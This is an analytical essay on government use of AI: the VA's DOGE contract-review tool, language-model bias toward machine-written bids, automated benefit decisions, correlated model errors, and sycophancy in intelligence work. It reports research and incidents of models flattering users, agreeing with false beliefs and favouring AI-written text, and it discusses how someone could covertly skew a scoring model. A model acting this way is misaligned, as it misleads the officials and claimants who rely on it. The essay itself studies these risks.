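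A current model could read a whole contract and look up its value, which would prevent most of the invented figures and supply some of the missing context. It would still have no definition of "multiple layers removed," and it could not determine whether a hospital had anyone to take over the work unless the VA supplied that information. The original model flagged more than 500 contracts as easy to bring in-house, although the VA had a hiring freeze and the administration aimed to cut around 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 jobs.

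### Thirty days for 90,000 contracts

The White House's executive order of 26 February 2025, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative*, gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia started at the VA on 17 March and finished the first version of his code the next day, ten days before the deadline, using AI to write some of it. He told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts in the time allowed "unless you write some code", and that even then it was not really possible.

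At one hour per contract, the review would have occupied more than 500 people full time for the month. That is a lot of work, but not unreasonable for an organization of the VA's size if the people who used each contract reviewed it. Checking only the 2,000 flagged contracts would have taken about a dozen people. A crude model can be useful for making such a shortlist, because a careful reader can still remove the contract for ceiling lifts from it.

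ProPublica reported that VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz called the use of DOGE's tool a "commonsense precedent" and said that decisions rested on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by employees, including the experts responsible for each contract. He also said the VA would not cancel services for veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia likewise said that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. On his blog, he wrote that the agency heads made the real decisions and let DOGE be the "fall guy", according to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025).

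VA employees described a much less thorough review in the weeks before Lavingia arrived. One employee had only a few hours to defend a contract. An internal email limited each defense to 255 characters, or about 40 words. Many employees could not tell who made the final decision. It is unclear whether the later reviews of the model's list were any better.

More time for review clearly helped. In late February, before the tool existed, the VA announced that it would cancel about 875 contracts, then halted the plan a day later. After another week of review, it had taken about 300 contracts, a third of the total, off the cancellation list, Military Times (2025) reported. People had made that list, and it was evidently poor too. The VA has since lost some of the staff who could catch such mistakes, as it cut its contracting workforce by about 15% between April and November 2025, according to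 the GAO.

### How many cancellations came from the list?

ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the VA later canceled. They included contracts for the maintenance of a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, the analysis of blood samples for a research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing care. This doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations, since officials might have canceled some of these contracts anyway.

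The larger totals are poor evidence of the tool's effect. VA officials spoke of nearly 600 cancellations, but the department had announced 585 of them two weeks before Lavingia wrote his code. Minority staff of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) counted more than 650 contracts terminated between 20 January and 30 May, most of them apparently for services to veterans or critical operations. The committee's senior Democrat and an independent senator asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, and complained that the official list of canceled contracts was full of errors. Without a reliable list, outsiders can't work out how much damage the model's advice did.

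### A preference that no single decision reveals

Anyone who reads the contract for the ceiling lifts can see that the model was wrong. A model's slight bias toward one kind of bidder is harder to catch, because each decision can look reasonable.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favor text that language models wrote. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models describe the same items. The same models then chose between a human and a machine description of each item, deciding which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. Each pair appeared in both orders, because many models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

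To check whether the machine-written text was simply better, the researchers asked 13 people, about six for each kind of item, to make the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the item with the machine-written description, leaving out the models' unclear answers.

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
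|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products, modest for papers, and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that thirteen research assistants are a weak standard of comparison. The models may also have noticed real qualities that people missed. But the two product descriptions were based on the same facts, so it is hard to see what a model could have learned about the product from their style.

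In a follow-up from October 2026, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin reanalyzed 21,828 choices from the original experiment to test whether each model prefers its own writing in particular. After allowing for how appealing each model's text was to all the other models, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often, and the margin of error includes zero. The test would very probably have detected a difference of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public.

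If models from different companies tend to favor the same options, an agency that used one company's model to check another's choices would probably find the same preference in both.

The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones still show the preference. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) comes closer to procurement, because its reviewers scored whole research proposals. Human reviewers gave proposals by people and by AI about the same average score, roughly 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written ones 4.47 and the human ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. Neither model favored proposals written by its own maker's models. The AI-written proposals tended to have unrealistic timelines and to promise too much, which a government would not want to reward in a contractor.

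### What one extra point does to 10,000 tenders

None of these experiments used real tenders, but a simple example shows what even a much smaller preference could do. Suppose a model scores bids out of 100 and gives every machine-written bid one point too many. In each of 10,000 tenders, the two leading bids are one by a person and one by a model. They are equally good on average, and the difference between the scores they deserve is spread evenly from 10 points in favor of one to 10 points in favor of the other. The extra point changes the winner only when the machine-written bid deserved to lose by less than a point:

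*changed awards = 10,000 × 1 ÷ 20 = 500*

Machine-written bids win 5,500 tenders instead of 5,000, and the companies that write their own lose a tenth of the contracts they should have won. If each contract is worth $200,000, the wrong bidders receive $100 million. In each of the 500 cases, the winner was less than a point worse than the loser, so the government hardly notices and no losing company could prove that its own result was wrong.

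An office that runs 40 such tenders a year would expect machine-written bids to win 22 of them instead of 20, but chance alone often moves that number by three. The excess would begin to stand out only after about 400 tenders, and only if someone recorded which bids a model had written.

Human evaluators aren't very consistent either. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that different reviewers' scores for the same grant application are often only weakly related. But if one reviewer likes confident prose and another distrusts it, their biases partly cancel out over many awards, whereas a single model's bias affects all 10,000 awards in the same way.

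An agency could test for the preference before using the model. It could have a model rewrite 200 old bids without changing their contents, then compare the score of each original with that of its rewrite. Laurito and colleagues modeled their experiment on studies that sent employers identical job applications under different names, and the same method would work here.

What the agency does with a low score also matters. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to sort research proposals, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Two human experts briefly review the lowest-scoring proposals, and the foundation rejects one at this stage only if both agree that it is weak. A biased score can still send a good proposal to this review, but the score alone is not enough to get it rejected.

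### How bidders would adapt

Companies would soon notice which bids won. After Lavingia published a version of his code, VA contractors wrote to ask him how to protect their contracts or why they had lost them. The firm that maintained the ceiling lifts could have protected its contract by putting "direct patient care" on the first page, but so could a supplier of something much less useful.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's advice to publish the rules behind automated decisions has a drawback when a language model assesses contracts. A bidder who knows the criteria in the model's prompt can change the text without improving the service, whereas a welfare recipient who knows how the agency calculates a debt can check it but cannot change last year's wages. Publication still helps outsiders find faults, but an agency that publishes its prompt should expect bidders to tailor their next bids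 to it.

In the tender example, companies that wrote their own bids would start using a model too. Once everyone did, all bidders would get the extra point and it would no longer affect who won. If all models shared the same preference, adapting would take little effort, because one style would suit whichever model the agency used. The unfairness would then fall mainly on companies that adapted late or could not afford the best models. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access a "gate tax", which people have to pay just to avoid discrimination.

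Bidders could go further and have a model score hundreds of drafts, then submit the one with the highest score. Scores would rise but become steadily less useful for judging who could do the work. Evaluators would need evidence that is harder to polish, such as past deliveries, site visits and calls to former clients. An agency that had let its experienced buyers go would find this difficult.

### Albania's AI "minister"

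Albania has, at least in name, given AI a more prominent place in procurement than any agency in Washington has. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a chatbot, would become a minister and help rid public tenders of corruption. According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

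Diella had less power than its title suggested. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person remained accountable for it. It is unclear which decisions, if any, Diella may legally make on its own.

Diella does not seem to have decided tenders in its first year. In October 2026 Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the use of AI in public procurement would begin that autumn. By mid-November Diella had acted as a spokesperson, presenting a new system of centralized purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

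Prosecutors have opened a major investigation into AKSHI. Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* relays the findings of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the suspected offense is bid-rigging, which Diella was supposed to prevent. The journalist Katerina Sula goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026), calling the chatbot a smokescreen for embezzlement. These are allegations against people, and they do not show that Diella has produced a wrong result.

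They do matter for what Albania plans next. An official who takes a bribe can usually influence only the tenders he handles. Whoever controls the instructions of a model that scores every bid in the country could add one point to a favored company's score each time, and the result would look like the accidental preference in the earlier example. An auditor from outside the agency would have to rerun old bids through the model with the companies' names swapped to detect it.

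## Language models in benefit offices: when every office makes the same mistake

An injured American veteran can claim disability compensation only from the Department of Veterans Affairs. If the department's software misses a medical record, the veteran depends on a caseworker, or later an appeals reviewer, to find it. These checks help much less if the caseworker and the reviewer rely on the same software.

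### What the software does in veterans' claims

In fiscal year 2025, more than 6.9 million veterans and their families received disability compensation from the VA, which paid out over $195 billion, according to *VA Disability Benefits*, by the GAO's chief scientist (Thomas, 2026). The VA's main AI tool for these claims is Automated Decision Support (ADS), which uses machine learning to collect evidence. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reports that ADS searches a veteran's file and federal records, then compiles a summary for the caseworker who sets the disability rating. ADS covers more than 170 diagnostic codes.

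For a Navy veteran, ADS can check whether he served close enough to certain areas to qualify and show the caseworker which requirements he meets. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, told Congress in April 2026 that the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". She said the average claim now took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025. Some of that gain must come from other causes, since the VA hired 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024 and then required them to work overtime.

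Employees and lawmakers complain about the tool's mistakes. Jason Anderson, a former VA claims rater, told The War Horse that ADS was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed. At a July hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the VA's automation and AI tools "often produce incorrect information" and made examiners feel like unpaid software testers (FedScoop, *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*). The VA replied that a trained employee decides every disability claim. But ADS can still contribute to a denial by leaving out the record that would have supported the claim. VA employees told Hogan (2026) that the tool's mistakes can delay or deny benefits (*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*).

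People often can't tell from a bad decision whether software caused it. Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, describes a denial letter to Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had had a stroke. The letter cited a medical opinion his doctor had never given and mentioned conditions he did not have. Rushing suspects somebody pasted in text from another veteran's letter, a mistake an overworked employee could make without AI.

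The VA points to an accuracy rate above 94%, the highest in two years. That rate counts individual medical issues. Representative Tim Kennedy noted that only 83.31% of whole claims were correct, which means about one in six contained an error. Both figures can be true because one claim can cover a bad knee, hearing loss and back pain, and a single mistake makes the whole claim wrong. If mistakes on different issues were independent, a claim with three issues would be entirely correct about 83% of the time (0.94³). Neither figure shows whether ADS has made decisions better or worse, because neither compares claims that went through the tool with claims that did not.

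### One fault in 8,000 decisions

The VA does let software decide some claims for death benefits without an employee. Since May 2020, a separate system, which uses fixed rules rather than a language model, has read death certificates and applications and granted monthly payments to survivors of veterans who died of a service-related condition. It passes any claim that fails a rule to staff.

The VA Office of Inspector General examined 160 of the roughly 8,100 grants that the system made between September 2023 and August 2024. Its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates from this sample that at least 8,000 of these grants contained a legal or procedural flaw. Most of the payments were justified. The flaws were mainly in the explanations, which typically listed only the death certificate as evidence and left out findings in the survivor's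 favor that would bind officials in any later review. At least 2% of the grants led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million.

A VA analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, a month before the launch. The office in charge closed the report that month because it believed the lists met the legal requirement. In November 2025 the inspector general found similar errors in 20 recent decisions. By then the fault had lasted about 66 months, longer than Robodebt, though it harmed each person far less.

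The VA's quality checks missed the problem because the checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the system had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit. Unlike the checklist for manual decisions, it did not cover whether the explanation met legal requirements. The VA has agreed to revise it.

Automated burial claims showed a similar pattern. The inspector general estimated that 83% of 12,500 such claims contained an error, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The system underpaid survivors in about 2,000 of them, by an average of about $950. Nearly all the errors involved payments for transporting the body, which the system handled wrongly in 79% of claims, while it processed 95% of burial plot allowances correctly. It also denied some transport claims that it should have sent to an employee.

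Auditors could trace these faults to particular rules. The VA also expects to use generative AI for document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication". Thomas warns that both users and the VA could miss errors in such opaque systems. The VA has indefinitely paused another program, which would have proposed a disability rating for the caseworker to approve.

### Fewer people to check the results

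US benefit agencies are expanding their use of software while losing the people who could check it. Budzinski said that the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, lost about 7,500 employees, or 13% of its staff, in the year to January 2026 (Romig and O'Connor, 2026, *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*). It has also assigned some of the remaining claims staff to answer the phones (Nextgov, 2026, *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones*).

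Some callers reach a chatbot first. John McGing, a former employee of the agency, called to ask how his son could avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The chatbot gave stock answers to general questions until it malfunctioned and connected him to a person, according to KFF Health News. It delayed his attempt to prevent a mistake, though it made no decision about his son's benefits.

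The agency's head, Frank Bisignano, defends the approach. "You can't just throw people at problems in this day and age," he told Congress in June (Office of Rep. Larson, *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics*, 2026). He said the agency was performing better than ever with fewer employees. The agency has reported that the backlog at its processing centers, once six million cases, fell by more than a million in 2025. An agency can improve on these measures of speed and service while making more wrong decisions.

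In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager who leads on security at the US Department of Agriculture, went further, saying that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was speaking about AI tools and network security rather than benefit claims. His department funds the country's main food-aid program, but state agencies decide who receives that aid.

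As further safeguards, Rojas proposed that AI agents do the work with "minimal privileges, minimal role" and report back to staff. They would run without a person only where the agency had a good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks and had set up a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the internet. The agency would monitor its networks and tools continuously. He also called for regulation of AI companies.

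These measures would limit what an agent could reach if it malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it. They would do little to prevent wrong decisions that the agent has permission to make. An agent allowed only to read one database and send one type of letter can still send a wrong letter to everyone in the database, and the network traffic will look normal.

An agency with few staff could instead recheck a random sample. Suppose it makes 100,000 automated decisions a month and employees redo 300 of them by hand, without seeing the software's answer. At an hour each, this takes about two full-time employees. If a fault affects 2% of decisions, the sample will contain six examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.2% (0.98³⁰⁰). A fault that affects one decision in 1,000 would harm 100 people a month, but a month's sample would miss it about three times in four. Sampling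 therefore can't replace appeals, and it doesn't satisfy the federal requirement of human oversight for high-impact AI. But it would very probably have exposed the flaws in the death-benefit letters within a month, provided the employees checked the explanations as well as the payments.

### How language models handle casework and budgets

Caseworkers often have more notes than they can read, which makes language models attractive. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was supervising some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1, a model that can run on an organization's own computers, to find caseworkers' notes relevant to the goals in each family's plan. They then compared the results with labels they had assigned by hand.

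The model could help caseworkers notice gaps in their work, but it failed to recognize the developments they most wanted help with, which take social work training to judge. For example, a father's plan may require him to learn to control his anger. A note that he attended every class is easy to find, but telling from the other notes whether his children are safer takes judgment. If caseworkers across a country read only the notes that one model selects, they will all miss the same kinds of warning.

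A model that detects when it is likely to be wrong could pass those cases to a person. Amsterdam, which abandoned the Smart Check fraud model, has tested more than 30 language models for use in Dutch government offices. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) scored factuality (how often a model answers correctly) separately from honesty (whether it indicates when it doesn't have the answer). Models that scored high on factuality did not necessarily score high on honesty. An office that chooses the model with the most correct answers may therefore get one that rarely signals uncertainty when it is wrong.

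Models from different companies can also share a bias. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas. Each model did this six times for Spain and six for Germany. On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German one, compared with 40–45% of actual European social spending. The closest result was Claude's 25.6% for Spain. The models gave housing about four times its actual share.

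If pensions received 15.3% of Spain's $390 billion instead of 40%, pensioners would get roughly $96 billion less. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. The 12 areas included education, justice and the environment, which do not appear in the breakdown of actual spending. The prompt also mentioned Spain's housing crisis and did not require the models to keep existing pension promises. The result is therefore better evidence of a tendency the models share than of how often they make mistakes.

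### When an appeal goes to the same model

The example here assumes that a model decides 5% of benefit claims wrongly, because none of these experiments measured the actual rate. If a second reader with the same error rate checks every claim, and the two readers' errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of claims.

Usually some errors coincide, because both readers stumble over the same unclear form or unusual illness. Correlation, written *r* here, measures this overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both readers get exactly the same cases wrong. When each reader has an error rate *p*:

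*share of claims that both get wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. With a correlation of 0.6:

*0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031*

Both readers are now wrong on 3.1% of claims, about twelve times as many as before, although neither has become less accurate.

Now let the second reader decide appeals. Out of 100,000 claims, the first reader gets 5,000 wrong, and suppose that all 5,000 people appeal.

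| Correlation between the two readers' errors | Wrong decisions upheld on appeal | Share of the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1,675 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 3,100 | 62% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 100% |

If the same model reads the same documents again, the correlation between its errors on the two readings will be close to 1. It may be slightly lower because a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, but this chance variation is an unreliable way to correct a mistake. New evidence from the claimant would help more.

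A person who errs three times as often as the model can still be the better check. A reviewer with an error rate of 15% upholds only 750 of the 5,000 wrong decisions if her errors are independent of the model's, though she would also overturn more of the correct ones. She loses much of this advantage if she works from the model's summary instead of the original file, just as Michigan's investigators repeated the software's errors when they followed its logic trees. Talking to a model can have a similar effect. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments from 2024 in which people who talked to a politically biased model shifted their budget choices toward its bias, even when that bias conflicted with their original views.

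### Would a second company's model help?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much the available models differ. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even those from different companies.

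The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not the correlation of 0.6 in the earlier example, because the formula depends on how often the models are wrong on the same case. When the only possible answers are "grant" and "deny", two models that are both wrong always agree.

The researchers' third experiment is closer to the work of a benefit office. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the same pairs themselves. They counted the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because a mistaken human rating makes both models appear to err in the same direction. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but if the link between accuracy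 and shared errors still holds, a larger share of those mistakes will coincide.

Shared errors also weaken quality control. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. An agency that uses a model to audit its automated decisions could therefore overstate their accuracy.

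### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same model algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, where one blight can destroy the whole harvest. In an influential 2021 paper, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed theoretically that two employers who share an algorithm can make worse hires overall than if each had judged independently, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either of them. When both use the same ranking, the employer who misses out on the first candidate takes the next name from a list with the same mistakes, whereas an independent ranking might have identified someone better.

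Rishi Bommasani and colleagues considered in 2022 how every employer may reject an applicant for the same reason. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Not all of these people were rejected in error, since competent employers would agree that some applicants don't fit the job.

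Suppose 100 disabled people each apply to three offices, for a veteran's pension, social security and food aid, and each office wrongly refuses 5% of them. That makes 15 wrong refusals on average. If the errors are independent, they fall on about 14 different people, nearly all of whom still receive the other two benefits. If all three offices use one model that misreads the same doctors' letters, the 15 refusals may fall on five people, who get nothing. The number of mistakes is the same, but a family can usually cope with losing one benefit much better than losing all three. Different legal tests in the three programs would reduce the overlap.

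The argument that monoculture can help job applicants does not carry over to people claiming benefits. According to work by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that Kim and colleagues cite, applicants can gain on average because roughly the same number of people are hired and those with several offers can choose the job they prefer. A claimant gains nothing from choosing between offices, and a wrong refusal does not free up a place for someone else.

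### When a shared fault is easier to fix

Human caseworkers also make many mistakes. The War Horse reports that the VA's accuracy on individual medical issues has been below its 98% target for more than a decade. It fell from close to 97% in early 2022 to 90% by the end of the Biden administration, according to the VA. Some people blame the fall on 10,000 new employees who needed time to learn the work. Two veterans with the same injury may also receive different ratings from different caseworkers, and no single correction will fix that.

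A shared fault can be repaired everywhere at once. In 2023 the inspector general found errors in 27% of the ADS-processed blood-pressure claims it reviewed. The lead auditor considered the problems largely fixable, according to MOAA's *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors*. The VA improved the system, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. Devlin says the VA now updates ADS every six to eight weeks, much faster than it could retrain thousands of employees.

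Whether a shared system does less harm than separate caseworkers depends largely on the correction delay. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a month and its caseworkers get 5% of them wrong. A model would get only 2% wrong, but it starts with a hidden fault that raises its error rate to 20% until somebody repairs it after *T* months. Over two years:

*caseworkers: 24 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 12,000 wrong decisions*

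*model: 10,000 × [0.20 × T + 0.02 × (24 − T)] = 4,800 + 1,800 × T*

The totals are equal when *T* is four months. If the office repairs the fault in two months, the model makes 8,400 wrong decisions and is clearly better. If nobody repairs it during the two years, the model makes 48,000, four times as many as the caseworkers.

The VA's schedule of updates would be fast enough in this example, but only after someone had noticed the fault and the department had accepted that it was one. An analyst noticed the incomplete evidence lists in time and reported them in 2020, but the VA closed the report. The calculation also leaves out appeals, which favor the caseworkers. An independent reviewer would correct most of their mistakes, while a reviewer who relied on the faulty model would uphold many of its errors. However, an office that has kept the original documents can correct a model's errors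 by rerunning old claims, as Australia could with its aged-care assessments. It can't correct the varied mistakes of hundreds of caseworkers this way.

A shared model is therefore the better choice where its decisions are regularly rechecked by people who do not rely on it, and the agency acts on what they find. The staff cuts make this less likely. If the VA needed to restore full human review, it could hire examiners again, but accuracy fell after its last round of hiring, which suggests that new examiners might need years to become as reliable as the people they replaced.

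## Intelligence analysis: when a model tells officials what they expect

Officials who read intelligence reports can rarely tell from their own knowledge that a report is wrong, whereas a claimant who is wrongly refused a benefit knows her own circumstances and can complain. A minister who is told that a foreign government has restarted a weapons program usually cannot check the claim, and the people who know the truth work for that government. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service.

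Analysts now delegate part of their work to language models. A sycophantic model agrees with what the analyst already believes, so the minister may receive the analyst's guess as a finding.

### What is publicly known

In September 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6, William Burns and Richard Moore, wrote in the Financial Times that their services used generative AI for tasks from summarizing to coming up with ideas ("ideation"). The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the US government, said in 2025 that it had begun to circulate some reports that no human had worked on. State Department diplomats use an internal chatbot, StateChat, to help them draft, translate and summarize. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its analysts search huge collections of data. Its cybersecurity chief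 expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

CIA director John Ratcliffe wants the agency to adopt AI quickly. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," he said in mid-2026 (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, goes further and warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they know it unless they change.

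No public case shows sycophancy causing an intelligence failure. This is weak reassurance, because agencies classify their reports and seldom publish their mistakes, and an analyst whose model agrees with her has no reason to complain. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices that the White House requires for other high-impact AI. The concern is based on laboratory tests and on the resemblance to an older failure that did not involve AI.

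### Iraq in 2002: false agreement without AI

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies said with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors then found no stockpiles of these weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

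One cause was that analysts expected Iraq to hide weapons programs, as it had before, so they tended to read unclear evidence as a sign of concealment. For instance, satellite images seemed to show growing activity at suspected chemical sites. But the United States had also started to photograph those sites more often, which could have produced the apparent growth by itself.

Reports that seemed to confirm each other came from very few people. Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The CIA could not question him before the war. A second source appeared to support him, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified that man as a fabricator in May 2002 and failed to withdraw his report. The commission also criticized the daily briefings for senior officials for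 constant repetition that gave the impression of many corroborating reports.

Some officials did disagree. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and the estimate printed its dissent.

A sycophantic model could contribute to both problems. It would repeat an analyst's expectation, and if analysts in several agencies shared that expectation, each would receive what looked like independent confirmation.

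### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy comes partly from the way developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people are shown pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

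Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this can turn a slight human preference for agreement into a strong tendency of the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 55% of the time. In the simplest version of the theory, all agreeing answers receive one score and all corrections another. Training then changes the odds of agreement, meaning the chance that the model agrees divided by the chance that it doesn't:

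*odds after training = odds before training × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^β*

Here *β* is how strongly training pushes the model toward high scores. Although the raters leaned only slightly toward agreement, a model that agreed with the false belief in 20% of its answers before training will agree in 40% when *β* is 5 and in 65% when *β* is 10.

A model is less likely to agree with the falsehood if it already knows the correct answer. If it agreed only once in 1,000 answers before training, the same pressure raises that to about seven in 1,000. A model therefore remains fairly reliable on settled facts, such as the boiling point of water. The risk is greater for intelligence questions because agencies mostly work on matters where the evidence is incomplete.

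Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. When the researchers had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, writing more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where endorsements scored higher and reduced it on the others. So human feedback can also teach a model to correct people, provided the raters reward correction.

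Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that confirm it. They have not tested this. If they are right, an intelligence agency should be wary of improving its model with ratings from the analysts who use it.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI made a related mistake on 24 April 2025, when it began to release an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Among other changes, OpenAI had trained the new version on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

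OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why its checks failed. The model did well in the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it released the model because the other results were favorable. OpenAI now thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

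By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction delay was about five days, compared with 22 months for Michigan's automatic fraud findings.

OpenAI could act quickly because it had an enormous user base to learn from and a working older version to return to. The flattery was also crude enough to notice. An agency that runs a model on a classified network has far fewer users, and they cannot post strange answers online for others to compare. If the model gives only slightly too much weight to the analyst's favorite explanation, the problem could go unnoticed for much longer.

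### How often models give way

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to endorse a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. These figures depend heavily on the questions used, so they don't estimate how often a model would mislead an intelligence analyst.

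Researchers can learn more about causes by changing a model in a controlled way. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a friendlier tone while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

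The warm models were wrong more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Retraining itself did not cause the damage, since three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies. A general loss of ability did not explain it either, since four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. An agency that relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

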